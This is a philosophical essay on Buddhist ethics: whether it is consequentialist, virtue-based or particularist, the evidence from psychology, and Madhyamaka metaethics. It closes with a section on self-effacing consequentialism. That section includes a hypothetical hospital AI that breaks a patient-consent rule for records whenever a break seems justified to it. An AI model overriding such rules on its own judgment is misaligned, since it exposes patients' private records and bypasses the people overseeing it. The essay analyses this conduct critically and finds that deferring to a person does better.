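Goodman also proposes a consequentialist version of the theory, in which awakened experience is the goal because awakened people do the most good. Garfield replies that although a bodhisattva aims at the good of others, *bodhicitta* is valuable because it is the only rational way to relate to the world, not because of that aim. This distinction is legitimate and resembles Kagan's between factors and foundations. But Garfield also claims that Śāntideva never considers trade-offs between suffering and benefit, which is hard to reconcile with the passage on downfalls, where a bodhisattva must cause small pains to prevent great ones.

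### When compassionate people disagree

For Garfield, the right act is the one that flows from the right kind of experience. Suppose two sisters are deciding whether to tell their dying father that his son is in prison. One thinks he would want to know, and the other wants his last weeks to be peaceful. If both are unselfish and already see him with compassion, Garfield's account doesn't help them decide. Two utilitarians might also disagree, but they would at least know what they were trying to predict. Goodman complains that Garfield leaves the conduct of an awakened person "inconceivable, indescribable and inexpressible".

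Hayes describes a method that might help. Buddhists mostly teach ethics through stories, and a student works out how closely the present case resembles the one in the story, as a lawyer does with a precedent. Hayes compares this to the way Zen students reflect on a *kōan*, a story or saying. But the sisters could find precedents for either answer. The Buddha's example of the pebble in the baby's mouth supports telling a painful truth, while the burning house in the *Lotus Sūtra* supports telling a kind lie.

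Hayes adds that what is appropriate for a person depends on her vows and her progress along the path. If one sister were a nun, she might have to refuse to tell a lie that her sister could tell. That could explain why both were acting well, but their father would still either hear the news or not.

Watching their own minds does give them some guidance. The second sister may discover that she mainly wants to avoid seeing her father cry, and change her mind. This practice can remove bad reasons, but it may leave two good ones. Garfield would probably accept this, because he is a particularist about actions and doesn't expect a rule to settle what to do.

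### Can people see clearly and act badly?

Garfield calls it a "rather optimistic" assumption that seeing the world correctly leads inevitably to appropriate action. A confidence trickster who is very good at perceiving what lonely people want seems to be a counterexample. Garfield could answer that the trickster is wrong about something more important, because he sees his own interests as mattering more than theirs. That may be true, but if nobody counts as seeing clearly until he cares about everyone equally, the assumption risks becoming true by definition.

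Someone who sees a choking child with perfect compassion still needs to know how to clear the child's airway. Tibetan authors also thought that acting well takes more than the right view. Simonds (2023) discusses their framework of view, meditation and action in *Lta sgom spyod gsum*. They gave priority to view but regarded its unity with action as the result of practice, so a practitioner can presumably have the right view for some time before she reliably acts on it.

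Hayes raises a more troubling objection, drawn from the Japanese Buddhist Shinran (1173–1263). Shinran spent much of his life on practices like those Garfield recommends and found that he was no less deluded or self-centred. He concluded that this was true of everyone, because the wish to be free of the ego itself comes from the ego. In his view, the only hope was to accept one's weakness and rely on something like grace from the Buddha Amitābha.

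One reply is that a project begun selfishly may change the person who pursues it. Some people take up meditation to sleep better and end up more concerned about others. But Shinran's failure is still evidence, because Garfield cannot rely on meditators who say the practice transformed them and ignore Shinran's report that diligent practice did not change him.

### Evidence from psychology

Garfield finds support in research on implicit bias, the associations that influence people's judgements without their noticing. In American studies, people were more likely to perceive an object as a gun when a Black person was holding it. People make these mistakes before they deliberate, and many who make them sincerely reject racism. But Garfield says that introspection can't detect implicit bias, so a meditator could examine her mind honestly and miss it. He recommends consulting other people and taking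 online tests. This is good advice, but it gives introspection a smaller role than Śāntideva did.

Researchers could test whether perception comes first by training one group to notice other people's distress and another to follow rules about helping, then observing both groups when helping requires a sacrifice. If Garfield is right, people in the first group should notice more before they help more, and the change in what they notice should account for the change in what they do. But action could also come first. Buddhaghosa's last remedy for a meditator who cannot stop resenting someone is to give that person a present, an act that changes the feeling. The experiment would test Garfield's psychological claim, but not his claim that ethics is fundamentally about evaluating perception.

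Existing studies mostly test whether meditation changes behaviour at all. *How to create a mindful community of practice* summarises meta-analyses that link mindfulness to helpfulness. However, there are signs of publication bias and no conclusive evidence that mindfulness changes actual behaviour, especially when helping requires sacrifice. There is also some evidence that being in a mindful state makes people less inclined to feel guilty and make amends.

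*Mindfulness training reduces the preference for proenvironmental outcomes* (Le Houcq Corbi, Koch and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment in Munich with 82 people aged 18 to 35. For 31 days, 42 of them did fifteen minutes of mindfulness training a day, and the other 40 took an equally long course on topics such as sleep and diet. Before and after the training, all participants chose between money for themselves and larger cuts in carbon emissions, and between keeping money and sharing it. The researchers carried out randomly selected choices, paying real money and buying and destroying emission certificates when someone had chosen to cut carbon.

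In one small study, a short online mindfulness course made people less willing to favour the environment or to share, contrary to the expectation that it would make them more generous. It had no effect on donations to environmental charities. The course included only three days on loving-kindness. The study is also a poor test of Śāntideva's method, because psychologists usually define mindfulness as attention without judgement, whereas Śāntideva's meditator watches for anger and vanity so that he can refuse to act on them. Still, the result counts against the idea that paying closer attention to one's experience is enough to make a person kinder.

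Compassion training has done better. In *Longitudinal effects of compassion training on emotion regulation and prosocial moral development*, Sun (2026) randomly assigned 34 classes (876 students) in four Chinese secondary schools to eight weeks of either compassion or relaxation training. A year later, the compassion group had gained 0.28 of a standard deviation more than the relaxation group on a measure of prosocial moral development. This advantage had shrunk somewhat since the end of the course, and only 59.6 percent of the students were still taking part.

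Students in the compassion group who became better at regulating their emotions tended to score higher on moral development at the next assessment. This fits the idea that changes in feeling precede changes in conduct, but Sun found no evidence that the link was stronger in the compassion group than in the relaxation group. The assessments also relied on self-reports. The course combined exercises in taking another person's perspective with role-play and practice at home, so the students may have learned to see other people differently, or they may just have practised being helpful.

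## Does Buddhist ethics resist classification altogether?

Garfield is not alone in thinking that the usual Western categories miss what matters in Buddhist ethics. Scholars who share this suspicion make four claims that are easy to run together:

- Pluralism: Buddhists recognise several values that do not reduce to one.
- Particularism: they judge what is right case by case, without deriving it from general principles.
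- Uniqueness: their ethics is one of a kind.
- Distortion: anyone who tries to classify their ethics will misrepresent it.

A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. Pluralism has by far the best evidence, but it is also the easiest to combine with a Western label. Harris's doubt about Śāntideva is different, since he thinks Śāntideva may have held a theory we cannot identify.

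### Several values

Vélez de Cea (2011), in *Value pluralism in early Buddhist ethics*, infers early Buddhist values from the precepts and from the good fortune the Buddha promises for good conduct. The ban on killing protects life, the ban on stealing protects property, and the ban on intoxicants protects mental health. The Buddha also tells Queen Mallikā that people gain beauty, influence and wealth by avoiding anger and envy and by giving to holy people. He probably saw some value in these goods, since he offered them as incentives.

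They might still matter only as means to nirvana. In one discourse, a monk called Rādha asks what seeing things correctly is for. The Buddha says it is for disenchantment, disenchantment is for dispassion, dispassion is for liberation, and liberation is for nirvana. When Rādha asks what nirvana is for, the Buddha tells him he has taken his questioning too far.

Vélez de Cea's best reply is that the First Precept protects animals, even though early Buddhists thought that animals could make no progress towards nirvana. Animals' lives must therefore matter for some other reason. A critic could answer that the animal may be human in its next life, or that the precept protects the killer's character. But someone who frees a deer from a trap is normally thinking about the deer, not about her own character or the deer's distant enlightenment.

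Keown now largely accepts pluralism about value. In *On the Good in Aristotle and Early Buddhism* (2017), he denies Vélez de Cea's charge that his earlier work confined the good to certain states of mind. His 2022 textbook says that no single value captures nirvana, which is in tension with his remark that either virtue or freedom from suffering must be foundational. Goodman also recognises more than one good, so the leading figures on both sides of the main dispute are pluralists about value.

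They can still disagree about which theory is correct because, as Vélez de Cea notes, having several values is different from having several principles for deciding which acts are right. He takes this distinction from the philosopher Susan Wolf. On Goodman's reading, a Buddhist has several values but only one principle, to produce as much good as possible.

Velez de Cea (2004), in *The Criteria of Goodness in the Pāli Nikāyas*, had already argued that early Buddhists used more than one criterion. He distinguishes acts that display the virtues of an awakened person from acts that merely create good conditions for acquiring those virtues. Someone who feeds monks only to be rich in her next life does the right thing without a good motive, and other people do wrong with good motives, so a good motive cannot be the only test. The argument is convincing, but it shows only that Buddhists assess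 motives and acts separately. Most utilitarians do the same, even though they have a single principle for acts.

Vélez de Cea's later paper, *The Dalai Lama and the Nature of Buddhist Ethics* (2013), raises a different problem for Goodman. He judges the Dalai Lama's ethics by the test that led Goodman to identify Śāntideva and Asaṅga as consequentialists. He concludes that it is a pluralistic virtue ethics, which is still a classification, and compares it with the theory of Christine Swanton, who thinks virtuous people respond to what matters in several ways, such as by promoting, respecting or loving it. The views of one modern Mahāyāna teacher cannot show what Śāntideva thought, but they are a good reason not to call Mahāyāna ethics as a whole consequentialist.

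### When values conflict

Pluralists face the objection that they cannot say what to do when two values conflict. Harvey suggests looking for a further consideration. If a son's decision to become a monk will make his parents unhappy, he can share his merit with them, and they may later benefit from his better character. If a lie would prevent harm, a person who thinks carefully may find a way to prevent the harm without lying. This is good practical advice, but sometimes there is no third option. The captain in the *Skill-in-Means Sūtra* looked for one for seven days and did not find it.

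Vélez de Cea answers that people can rank values even if they cannot measure them on a common scale. No amount of wealth equals a given number of lives, but life still matters more than wealth. He ranks the wisdom and virtues that make up nirvana first, as "ultimate" values. Everything else, including life, health and friendship, is "penultimate".

Suppose a monk is meditating when a child falls into a pond. Vélez de Cea ranks wisdom as an ultimate value and the child's life as a penultimate one, so on a strict reading of his ranking the monk should go on meditating. Vélez de Cea could reply that compassion is also an ultimate value, and that a compassionate monk would go to the child. But the monk then has to choose between wisdom and compassion, and Vélez de Cea concedes that the early texts may not always rank these two in the same order. His ranking works best for choices that few Buddhists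 would find difficult, such as wisdom over wealth.

The objection therefore succeeds against pluralism as a guide to action. It is much weaker against pluralism as a description of what Buddhists believed, because people often hold several values without a formula for combining them. Goodman's theory has a similar gap, since no Buddhist author says how much happiness a unit of virtue is worth.

### Case by case

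Charles Hallisey's 1996 article criticised scholars for assuming that Theravāda Buddhists must have a single moral theory. According to Schilbrack's *The General and the Particular in Theravāda Ethics* (1997), Hallisey describes their particularism in two very different ways, as including many theories and as having no theory at all. Only the second would leave scholars with nothing to classify, because they can try to classify each of many theories.

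Particularists often think stories teach ethics better than theories do, because stories include details that theories leave out. The discourse about the baby with a pebble in its mouth, for example, helps readers see how harsh speech can be compassionate, even though it is on the standard list of bad actions. But the Buddha also gives a general rule in the same discourse. He never says anything untrue or unhelpful, and when something is true and helpful but unwelcome, he waits for the right time to say it, so only the timing requires him to judge the particular case.

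This supports Schilbrack, who accepts that the tradition contains more than one theory but sees no reason to stop looking for its general features. In *Some Problems with Particularism*, Keown (2013) likewise argues that the passages particularists cite are consistent with a general theory.

Part of the disagreement comes from how people use the word "particularism". In his textbook, Keown treats the Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross as the classic particularist. Ross listed several basic duties, such as keeping promises, helping people, not harming them and being fair, and thought people must use their judgement when these duties conflict. But philosophers now usually class Ross as a generalist, because he thought having made a promise always counts in favour of keeping it. A thoroughgoing particularist denies this and says the same feature can count for one act and against another. Most of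 the Buddhist evidence fits Ross better. On Harvey's account, for instance, harm to others always counts against an act, even when something else outweighs it.

Keown's main objection is that some acts are "contrary to Dhamma", the Buddha's teaching about how things are, and that Theravāda Buddhists do not think any circumstances excuse them. A person who sincerely believes she is acting for the best can still create bad karma. An awakened person cannot break any of the first four precepts, whatever the situation. These absolute prohibitions are strong evidence against a particularist reading of the Theravāda, although they leave many other decisions to individual judgement.

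Mahāyāna authors allowed more exceptions, but Asaṅga set conditions for each of his, as someone refining a rule would. Sridharan argues for particularism from Buddhist metaphysics, and Garfield from the importance of perception, so neither argument depends on Asaṅga reasoning case by case.

Keown also complains that writers who use Ross's approach, such as Tessa Bartholomeusz in her study of just-war thinking in Sri Lanka, do not adequately analyse the dilemmas they describe. If a king has to weigh non-violence against the defence of Buddhism, Ross can only advise him to judge carefully. That advice does not help him tell good judgement from bad, since the arahants who told King Duṭṭhagāmaṇi that he had killed one and a half people were also exercising judgement.

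According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, A. C. Ewing argued in 1929 that consequentialism and deontology were the only plausible theories based on principles, that both failed, and that morality therefore had no principles. Ross proposed his list of duties a year later. Those who conclude that Buddhists had no ethical theory because Keown's and Goodman's do not quite fit risk overlooking another possible theory in the same way.

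### One of a kind?

Harvey ends his study of *kusala* by collecting thirteen features of unwholesome acts from the Pali scriptures and commentaries. He compares them with utilitarianism, Kant's ethics, Aristotle's virtue ethics and moral realism, by which he means the view that certain acts are wrong as a matter of fact.

| Feature of an unwholesome act | Where Harvey finds a Western counterpart |
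|---|---|
| 1. It begins with unwise attention | Nowhere |
| 2. It comes from greed, hatred or delusion | Virtue ethics |
| 3. It is a listed wrong, such as killing or lying | Realism, and partly the others |
| 4. It is intentional, and the volition is unwholesome | Kant |
| 5. It is "dark", corrupt and blameworthy | Perhaps Kant |
| 6. It brings pain or injury to oneself or others | Utilitarianism |
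| 7. Someone who saw the facts correctly would expect the harm | Perhaps utilitarianism |
| 8. The agent would not want others to do it to him | Kant |
| 9. Wise people criticise it | Nowhere |
| 10. It is "not to be done" | Kant |
| 11. It brings the agent karmic pain | Nowhere |
| 12. It strengthens bad traits | Virtue ethics |
| 13. It obscures wisdom and leads away from nirvana | Virtue ethics, by analogy |

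No Western theory covers the whole list, so Harvey agrees with Vélez de Cea that early Buddhist ethics is "one of a kind". But the three features for which he finds no Western counterpart at all do not help to make an act wrong. Unwise attention is a cause of the act, the criticism of wise people is a sign that it is wrong, and karmic pain is, as Harvey argues, only a result. Without these three, the case for uniqueness depends mainly on nirvana.

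Keown replies that Hindu ethics could account for nearly everything on the list, and so could Western virtue ethics if we leave out karma and rebirth. He also points out that Christians have the Ten Commandments, the virtues of faith, hope and charity, and the prospect of eternal happiness in heaven. Nobody calls Christian ethics one of a kind for combining rules, virtues and outcomes.

The comparison counts against Harvey's argument, since a mixture of features is not enough to make an ethics unique. It gives less support to Keown's hope of finding an order behind the mixture, because Christian theologians such as Thomas Aquinas wrote long systematic accounts of how law, virtue and happiness are related, whereas Buddhists mostly did not.

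Buddhist ethics could belong to a wider family of ethical theories even if its goal, nirvana, is unique. Christians seek union with God, which is just as distinctive, so by this standard nearly every religion has an ethics of its own kind. By 2011, Vélez de Cea himself was describing early Buddhism as a pluralistic approach to virtue ethics. If he still thought it was one of a kind, he must have meant an unusual kind of virtue ethics.

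### What comparison might distort

In *Theory and Comparison in the Discussion of Buddhist Ethics*, Michael Barnhart doubts that virtue ethics, deontology or consequentialism is the best way to understand Buddhism. He contrasts scholars who apply these theories with others who take a less theoretical or more "indigenous" approach, such as William LaFleur, whose book on abortion in Japan describes Buddhists as piecing together a moral outlook from whatever their culture offers. Barnhart thinks Western theories mostly lack the spirit of Buddhist ethics, but he does not infer that Buddhism is unique, because he finds similar aims among some contemporary analytic philosophers.

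On Love of All Wisdom, Lele argues that modern analytic philosophers care mostly about procedures for making decisions. A programmer could make a robot follow a consequentialist or a deontological procedure, and philosophers call any other approach to ethics "virtue ethics". Buddhaghosa was less interested in single decisions than in the habits behind them, so a scholar who asks which procedure he used will overlook most of what he wrote.

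This warning is fair, but Lele's view of moral theory is too narrow. Many consequentialists offer a standard for what makes acts or traits good but advise people not to use it to make decisions. Siderits's aretaic consequentialism is primarily about traits. We can ask why Buddhaghosa thought some habits were better than others without pretending that he was mainly interested in decisions.

Patheos' *Contemporary Work and Debates* compares attempts to classify Buddhist ethics to the ten positions that the Buddha refused to adopt because they do not lead to awakening. This comparison does not show that Buddhist ethics can't be classified, because a question can have an answer even if answering it does not lead to awakening.

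Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont make a stronger version of the distortion claim about Confucianism. They say that Western philosophers analyse abstract concepts and arguments, while Confucians describe concrete roles to help people improve. In *Confucianism, Buddhism, and Virtue Ethics*, Bradford Cokelet (2016) replies that we cannot tell which method improves people until we know what a good person is like, and that analysis helps to clarify this. He also hopes that comparison will expose Western assumptions, which is more likely if scholars state them openly.

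Cokelet thinks the debate has suffered because scholars don't share definitions. Fink, for example, counts a view as consequentialist if it values generosity because it improves the giver, whereas many philosophers would call such a view virtue ethics. So two scholars could agree about every passage in Buddhaghosa and still classify his ethics differently.

Cokelet proposes separating three things: the most basic facts about what is good, the motives of a good person, and judgements about particular acts. Goodman cites bodhisattvas who sacrifice themselves for others, but this evidence is about motives and acts. An Aristotelian could admire the same bodhisattvas if she believed that human beings function best when completely impartial.

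To find the basic facts, Cokelet distinguishes what is good for someone from what deserves approval. Being in a coma is bad for a person but not shameful. Early Buddhists seem to have recognised both kinds of badness, since they called unwholesome acts blameworthy as well as painful. Ānanda's answers to King Pasenadi leave open the harder question of whether such acts deserve blame only because they hurt someone.

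## If all things are empty, can moral claims be true?

Cokelet wants scholars to look for the most basic facts about what is good. Members of the Madhyamaka school, including Śāntideva and Candrakīrti, would have doubted that there are any. They held that all things are empty, meaning that nothing has a nature independent of other things. If suffering and compassion are empty too, it is hard to see what makes one bad and the other good.

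### The coin

A one-euro coin is worth one euro because people treat it as money. Buddhists call a truth like this conventional. Abhidharma scholars hold that the coin, like a person, is really a great many simple events, which exist whatever anyone thinks about them, and that only statements about such events are ultimately true.

Finnigan (2018), in *Madhyamaka Ethics*, explains that these scholars credited each simple event with *svabhāva*, an essence or intrinsic nature. Nāgārjuna, the founder of Madhyamaka, argued that nothing has one:

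1. A thing with an intrinsic nature would exist independently of everything else.
2. Everything that exists depends on causes.
3. So nothing has an intrinsic nature.

The first step is open to question. An Abhidharma scholar could say that a twinge of pain has causes but still hurts by its own nature. Finnigan also notes that historians disagree about whether the Abhidharma concept of own nature implied independence.

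If Nāgārjuna is right, the coin's metal is as empty as its value. The coin still exists, but only conventionally, which on the usual reading of Nāgārjuna is the only way anything exists.

People can be wrong about conventional things. A forged coin is not a euro even if every shopkeeper in town accepts it. But if everyone stopped using euros, a genuine coin would be worth no more than its metal. The wrongness of cruelty might be like forgery, which a whole town can fail to notice, or like the coin's buying power, which lasts only as long as people keep using euros.

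Suppose nearly everyone in a society accepts slavery, including many of the slaves. If moral truths depend on agreement, as money's buying power does, then slavery is not wrong there, and the few people who condemn it are mistaken. The Buddhist magazine Tricycle describes the fear that moral rules would then be whatever a society, or its elite, agrees on.

In *Moonpaths* (2016), the Cowherds ask whether moral principles can bind anyone if persons and actions are only conventionally real. They are a group of scholars, including Garfield, Siderits and Finnigan, named after the herdsmen who stand for common sense in these discussions. They disagree on the answer. Westerhoff treats Śāntideva's verses on ownerless suffering as a meditation. Goodman tries to argue from Madhyamaka to consequentialism.

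### Agreeing with the world

Candrakīrti quoted a scripture in which the Buddha says, "The world argues with me. I don't argue with the world." The Buddha then accepts whatever the world agrees exists. In the eighth century, Kamalaśīla complained that this approach made every common belief true, including the mistakes the Buddha blamed for suffering.

Tom Tillemans, another of the Cowherds, thinks conventional truth can be more than majority opinion. In *Madhyamaka Buddhist ethics* (2011), he calls equating the two the worst way to interpret Candrakīrti. He points to a work by Āryadeva, a third-century follower of Nāgārjuna, and to Candrakīrti's commentary on it. Both philosophers try to show that people's superficial attitudes conflict with what they would accept on reflection. A king, for instance, thinks himself superior but lives off other people's work. He may call himself the father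 of his people, but if he is violent or corrupt he deserves to be denounced.

A critic could say much the same to a slave owner, who also lives off other people's work and would be outraged if pirates enslaved his son. The critic doesn't need ultimate moral facts to point this out.

These authors also relied on karma, which Tillemans sees as a problem because ordinary observation and inference cannot establish what an act will bring about in a later life. Āryadeva answered that the Buddha was right about emptiness, so we should trust him about karma too. Tillemans rightly finds this unsatisfactory, since someone can be an excellent philosopher and know nothing about the next life. In the slave society, the critic would lose little by giving up karma. She could no longer threaten the owners with hell, but they would be unable to claim that the slaves had earned their condition in past lives.

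Criticism from within only works if people's deeper intuitions are better than their superficial ones. It also matters whose intuitions count. Amy Donahue accused the Cowherds of presenting an oppressor class's common sense as everyone's, and the Cowherds responded in *Is Moonshadows Lunacy?* (2014). Her charge is a serious objection to any appeal to what "the world" accepts. The world includes slaves, so people may never have agreed about slavery.

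### Finnigan's search for a foundation

In *Madhyamaka Buddhist Meta-ethics* (2015), Finnigan grants that people who already accept that suffering is bad can reason about particular acts. But she thinks Tillemans has not answered the harder and more important question of what justifies accepting that suffering is bad. This question belongs to metaethics, which studies the status of moral claims.

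She considers several answers open to someone who follows Candrakīrti. Her own examples include abortion, veganism and monastic rules that treat nuns differently from monks, but the answers also run into trouble in the slave society:

| What might justify "slavery is wrong" | The difficulty |
|---|---|
| Intuitions that everyone shares | The owners do not share them |
| The intuitions of one's own group | The owners have a group too |
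| Facts about what causes pain | The facts alone do not imply that causing pain is wrong |
| The most widely held intuition | Slavery becomes right if enough people come to favour it |
| An axiom, such as "suffering is bad" | The owners can pick a different axiom |
| Nothing, because moral claims express attitudes and do not state facts | The owners express the opposite attitude |

The last answer, which philosophers call non-cognitivism, looks attractive because it needs no moral facts, conventional or ultimate. But someone who approves of slavery can still accept the sentence "If slavery is wrong, the law should forbid it." He isn't expressing disapproval of slavery, so "slavery is wrong" must mean something else there. Non-cognitivists have proposed solutions, but they admit that their theory departs from what ordinary people think they are doing when they call something wrong. That makes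 it hard for a philosopher who has promised not to argue with the world to adopt it. It would also mean that Buddhists agree about compassion only because of a shared upbringing, whereas they believe they agree because they understand something.

In the 2018 chapter, Finnigan considers a more flexible version of Madhyamaka, which Tillemans associates with Tsongkhapa. It allows people to test common beliefs for consistency and check them against observation, inference and reliable testimony. They could then refute a slave owner who says that slaves cannot run their own lives. But these methods only establish facts, so a defender of this view might add that acts are good if they lead to nirvana or form part of it. An owner who does not want nirvana could ask why he should care. If the defender replies that everyone strives for it by nature, the owner does have a reason to free his slaves, but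 that reason is his own liberation, and the obvious objection to slavery is about the slaves' freedom.

Finnigan's arguments are convincing, but she sets a very high standard. Hardly any moral theory, Buddhist or Western, derives its first principle from something non-moral. She suspects that other Buddhists would do no better. If she is right, emptiness may not be the source of the difficulty.

### A humble slave owner and a clear-minded one

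Jonathan Gold accepts relativism and denies that it is dangerous. *The Coherence of Buddhism* (2023) defends a Buddhist scepticism in which seeing the limits of our concepts makes us humbler about our views and so helps us improve them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gold regards ethics as "always and only practical and psychological", a practice that people have built together to make life less painful. He answers the worry that relativists could justify anything by arguing that some views are psychologically difficult, though not impossible, to combine with relativism. A racist relativist, for example, would have to think both that one race is naturally inferior to another and that this opinion is a product of his circumstances and not ultimately true.

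Gold's answer works best against owners who believe that slaves are inferior by nature. It does little against one who says, "I know my views come from my upbringing, and I also know that I like not having to work." Humility might also weaken the abolitionist's confidence. Gold can still say that slavery causes a great deal of pain, which ethics is meant to reduce. But if the owners built their society's ethics mainly to reduce their own pain, he needs a reason from outside relativism to count the slaves' pain equally.

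Jake Davis (not Gordon Davis, who also writes on Buddhist ethics) proposes that moral truth consists of what everyone with a sufficiently calm, clear and insightful mind would accept, so a whole society can be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he begins from early discourses in which the Buddha tells people to avoid whatever the wise would criticise. On his account, the approval of people with such minds makes an act right, even if they often approve of acts for their good results. Davis offers this as an account of early Buddhism, but it doesn't require goodness to have an intrinsic nature, so a follower of Nāgārjuna could perhaps adopt it.

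If greed and fear cloud the minds of everyone in the slave society, their agreement doesn't count. But a slave owner could meditate daily, rarely get angry and still see no need to free anyone. Davis could say that this man's mind isn't clear, but he would then have to explain what the man fails to see. If the answer is that slavery is wrong, the definition is circular. If the answer is how much his slaves suffer, then their suffering seems to explain why slavery is wrong, and the judgement of the wise only helps us recognise that it is.

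Ānanda's answers to King Pasenadi support the same conclusion, since they begin with what the wise censure and end with injury and affliction. Davis's account also requires the wise to be unanimous, but experienced Buddhists have disagreed about serious matters, such as whether anyone can kill out of compassion.

### Does Buddhist ethics need ultimate moral truths?

Gordon Davis (2013), in *Moral Realism and Anti-Realism Outside the West*, argues that Madhyamaka cannot support the compassion its followers recommend. He imagines an egoist who thinks compassion is a waste of effort. Buddhists want to say that this person is mistaken, but Davis thinks they cannot if there are no ultimate moral truths and conventional ones are relative to a community or a path. On that view, the last compassionate person in a world of egoists could only insist on compassion, with no grounds for calling the egoists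 mistaken.

Calling compassion a skilful means does not help, because we can ask what purpose it serves and why that purpose matters. If the answer is another skilful means, we can ask again. Davis suggests that Buddhists look instead to Yogācāra, the other main school of Indian Mahāyāna philosophy. He reads Vasubandhu, one of its founders, as holding that the value of nirvana, and of helping all beings to reach it, is an ultimate truth.

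On this view, the slave owners are wrong whatever anyone thinks. But Davis says that the Yogācāra authors placed such truths beyond language and concepts, so it is hard to see how anyone could learn from these truths that slavery in particular is wrong. He argues that Buddhist ethics needs moral realism (the view that there are objective moral facts), but he does not argue that moral realism is true.

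*Madhyamaka Metaethics* (2023) goes to the other extreme and recommends giving up sincere moral beliefs altogether, while sometimes pretending that a moral judgement is true when the pretence would do good. A person who followed this advice might still help slaves escape, but if one of them asked her whether slavery was wrong, she could only pretend to believe that it was.

Tillemans's approach seems the best of these for a society like the one I have described, if we add the tests of evidence that Tsongkhapa allowed. Real defenders of slavery tend to rely on false beliefs about slaves and on standards they would not accept for themselves, and a critic can attack both without appealing to ultimate truth. But she has no further argument to offer an owner who knows all the facts, applies his principles consistently and does not care. A realist can add that this owner is mistaken, but is no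 more likely to persuade him.

### Does emptiness favour either theory?

If everything is empty, neither consequentialism nor virtue ethics can be ultimately true, but the same goes for chemistry. Finnigan compares conventional truths to the claims of biochemists and quantum physicists, who describe the world in different terms and can both be right within their own frameworks. This comparison doesn't easily reconcile Keown and Goodman, because a utilitarian and an Aristotelian disagree about whether to kill a harmless passenger to save everyone else on a ship, whereas biochemists and physicists don't give conflicting advice.

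Emptiness weakens one argument for consequentialism, because Śāntideva's case against selfishness relied on pains being more real than persons. It also strengthens the reply to Siderits's objection that no-self rules out virtue ethics, since a conventional person is as real as the suffering a consequentialist wants to prevent. Keown's version of virtue ethics may still conflict with no-self. Finnigan (2011), in *Buddhist metaethics*, points out that Keown explains moral choice by a "core of the personality", which sounds much like the self that Buddhists deny. Other virtue ethicists could leave out such a core.

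None of this is an argument for virtue ethics. In the notes to her 2015 paper, Finnigan observes that the attempt to ground morality in facts about pain would suit a consequentialist, if it worked. Appealing to the most widely held intuitions would suit a virtue ethicist, since most people probably think compassion and kindness are good in themselves. But then only a survey could decide between the theories, and she expects many philosophers to find that unsatisfying.

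Lele thinks that a conventional ethics leaves room for more values than Śāntideva recognised. He suggests in Love of All Wisdom's *Sketching a Buddhist existentialism* (2024) that if good and bad are conventional, they can depend on the aims people have on reflection, which may include self-expression as well as the removal of suffering. He adds that people must pursue these aims knowing that they and the world are empty, or they will suffer more. Emptiness permits this view, which fits Lele's preference for an ethics of flourishing, but doesn't require it. A utilitarian could accept his account of convention and still say that, on reflection, she cares most about suffering.

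Goodman allows that the most advanced bodhisattvas hold no ethical theory. As Gordon Davis describes his view, people at the first two levels of compassion can consciously use consequentialist reasoning. At the third, which depends on realising emptiness, they are not committed to any theory, though consequentialism still distinguishes right from wrong. Davis objects that Goodman has built his theory "in a phantom city", because nothing in Madhyamaka could make it correct. The objection is fair if Goodman claims that emptiness proves consequentialism. If he claims only that consequentialism best describes what compassionate people do, he needs evidence about their conduct, and a virtue ethicist can appeal to the same evidence.

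## Would a consequentialist build an AI that maximises good outcomes?

Goodman thinks the most advanced bodhisattvas do what is best without using a moral theory to decide what that is. Western consequentialists have also argued that a correct account of what makes acts right may be a poor guide to decisions. If so, someone who wants an AI system to do as much good as possible might have reason not to give it that aim.

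### When aiming at the best outcome backfires

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagined people whose only motive was to make outcomes as good as possible. He thought a world of these "pure do-gooders" would be worse than a world of people with some other motives. Pure do-gooders could not love particular people as strongly as most of us do, and much of human happiness depends on that love.

A consequentialist should therefore want people to keep some motives that occasionally lead them to do less good than they could. Parfit's example is Clare, a mother who benefits her child instead of giving a stranger a much greater benefit. By consequentialist standards she acts wrongly, but she acts out of a love that it would be wrong for her to lose. Parfit called this "blameless wrongdoing".

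A moral theory is self-effacing if, by its own standard, people should not use it to decide what to do, or should not even believe it. Parfit accepted that consequentialism might be self-effacing but denied that this would make it false.

Peter Railton's "Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality" (1984) describes two husbands. John takes excellent care of his wife, Anne, and explains that he is well placed to help her because he knows her needs better than anyone else does. Anne is hurt by this explanation. Siderits gives almost the same reason for flossing one's own teeth, but in that case no one is hurt by it. Juan simply loves his wife, Linda. When she is feeling low, he pays for an extra trip to see her, although the same money could have paid for a well in a drought-stricken village. He would change how he lives if he came to believe that it made the world worse, but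 he doesn't apply that test to every decision. Railton calls someone like Juan a "sophisticated consequentialist".

Buddhist training also separates the goal from the method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, practitioners follow rules until their minds are developed enough to benefit others spontaneously. Siderits's aretaic consequentialism would explain this training by the happiness that good traits produce. But unlike Juan, who always has a consequentialist standard to fall back on, a Buddhist novice may never have thought of one.

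The encyclopedia also discusses whether someone who foresaw the 1940s would have been justified in killing Hitler in 1930. On Asaṅga's principles, the killing seems justified if the killer had compassion for Hitler and acted partly for Hitler's sake. This conclusion depends mostly on the foreknowledge. Many people in 1930 were convinced that some politician had to die, and a policy of letting each of them act on that conviction would have led to many deaths besides Hitler's.

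### One act or a thousand

We can state the difference between judging acts and judging dispositions formally. Let *p(s)* be how often situation *s* arises, *v(a, s)* the value of doing act *a* in *s*, and *d(s)* what an agent with disposition *d* does in *s*, mistakes included.

- Judging each act: in every situation, choose the *a* with the highest *v(a, s)*.
- Judging dispositions: choose the *d* with the highest total of *p(s)* × *v(d(s), s)* over all situations.

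The two methods would recommend the same conduct to an agent who never made mistakes. But nobody can acquire a disposition to do whatever is best. The closest anyone can get is a disposition to do whatever seems best, which may produce less good overall than following a simple rule. The formula also leaves out benefits that don't come through acts, such as the comfort Linda gets from knowing that Juan loves her.

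Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to handle requests for medical records, with a rule against releasing any record without the patient's permission. Out of 1,000 requests, 10 justify breaking the rule, perhaps because someone's life is in danger. The system recognises 95% of these, but it also wrongly breaks the rule in 5% of the other 990. Compared with keeping the rule, each justified release gains 10 units of value and each unjustified one loses 20.

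| What the system does | Right breaks | Wrong breaks | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps the rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Breaks it whenever that seems justified | 9.5 | 49.5 | 95 − 990 = −895 |
| Breaks it only in the clearest cases | 5 | 1 | 50 − 20 = 30 |
| Asks a person whenever a break seems justified | 9.5 | 0 | 95 − 59 = 36 |

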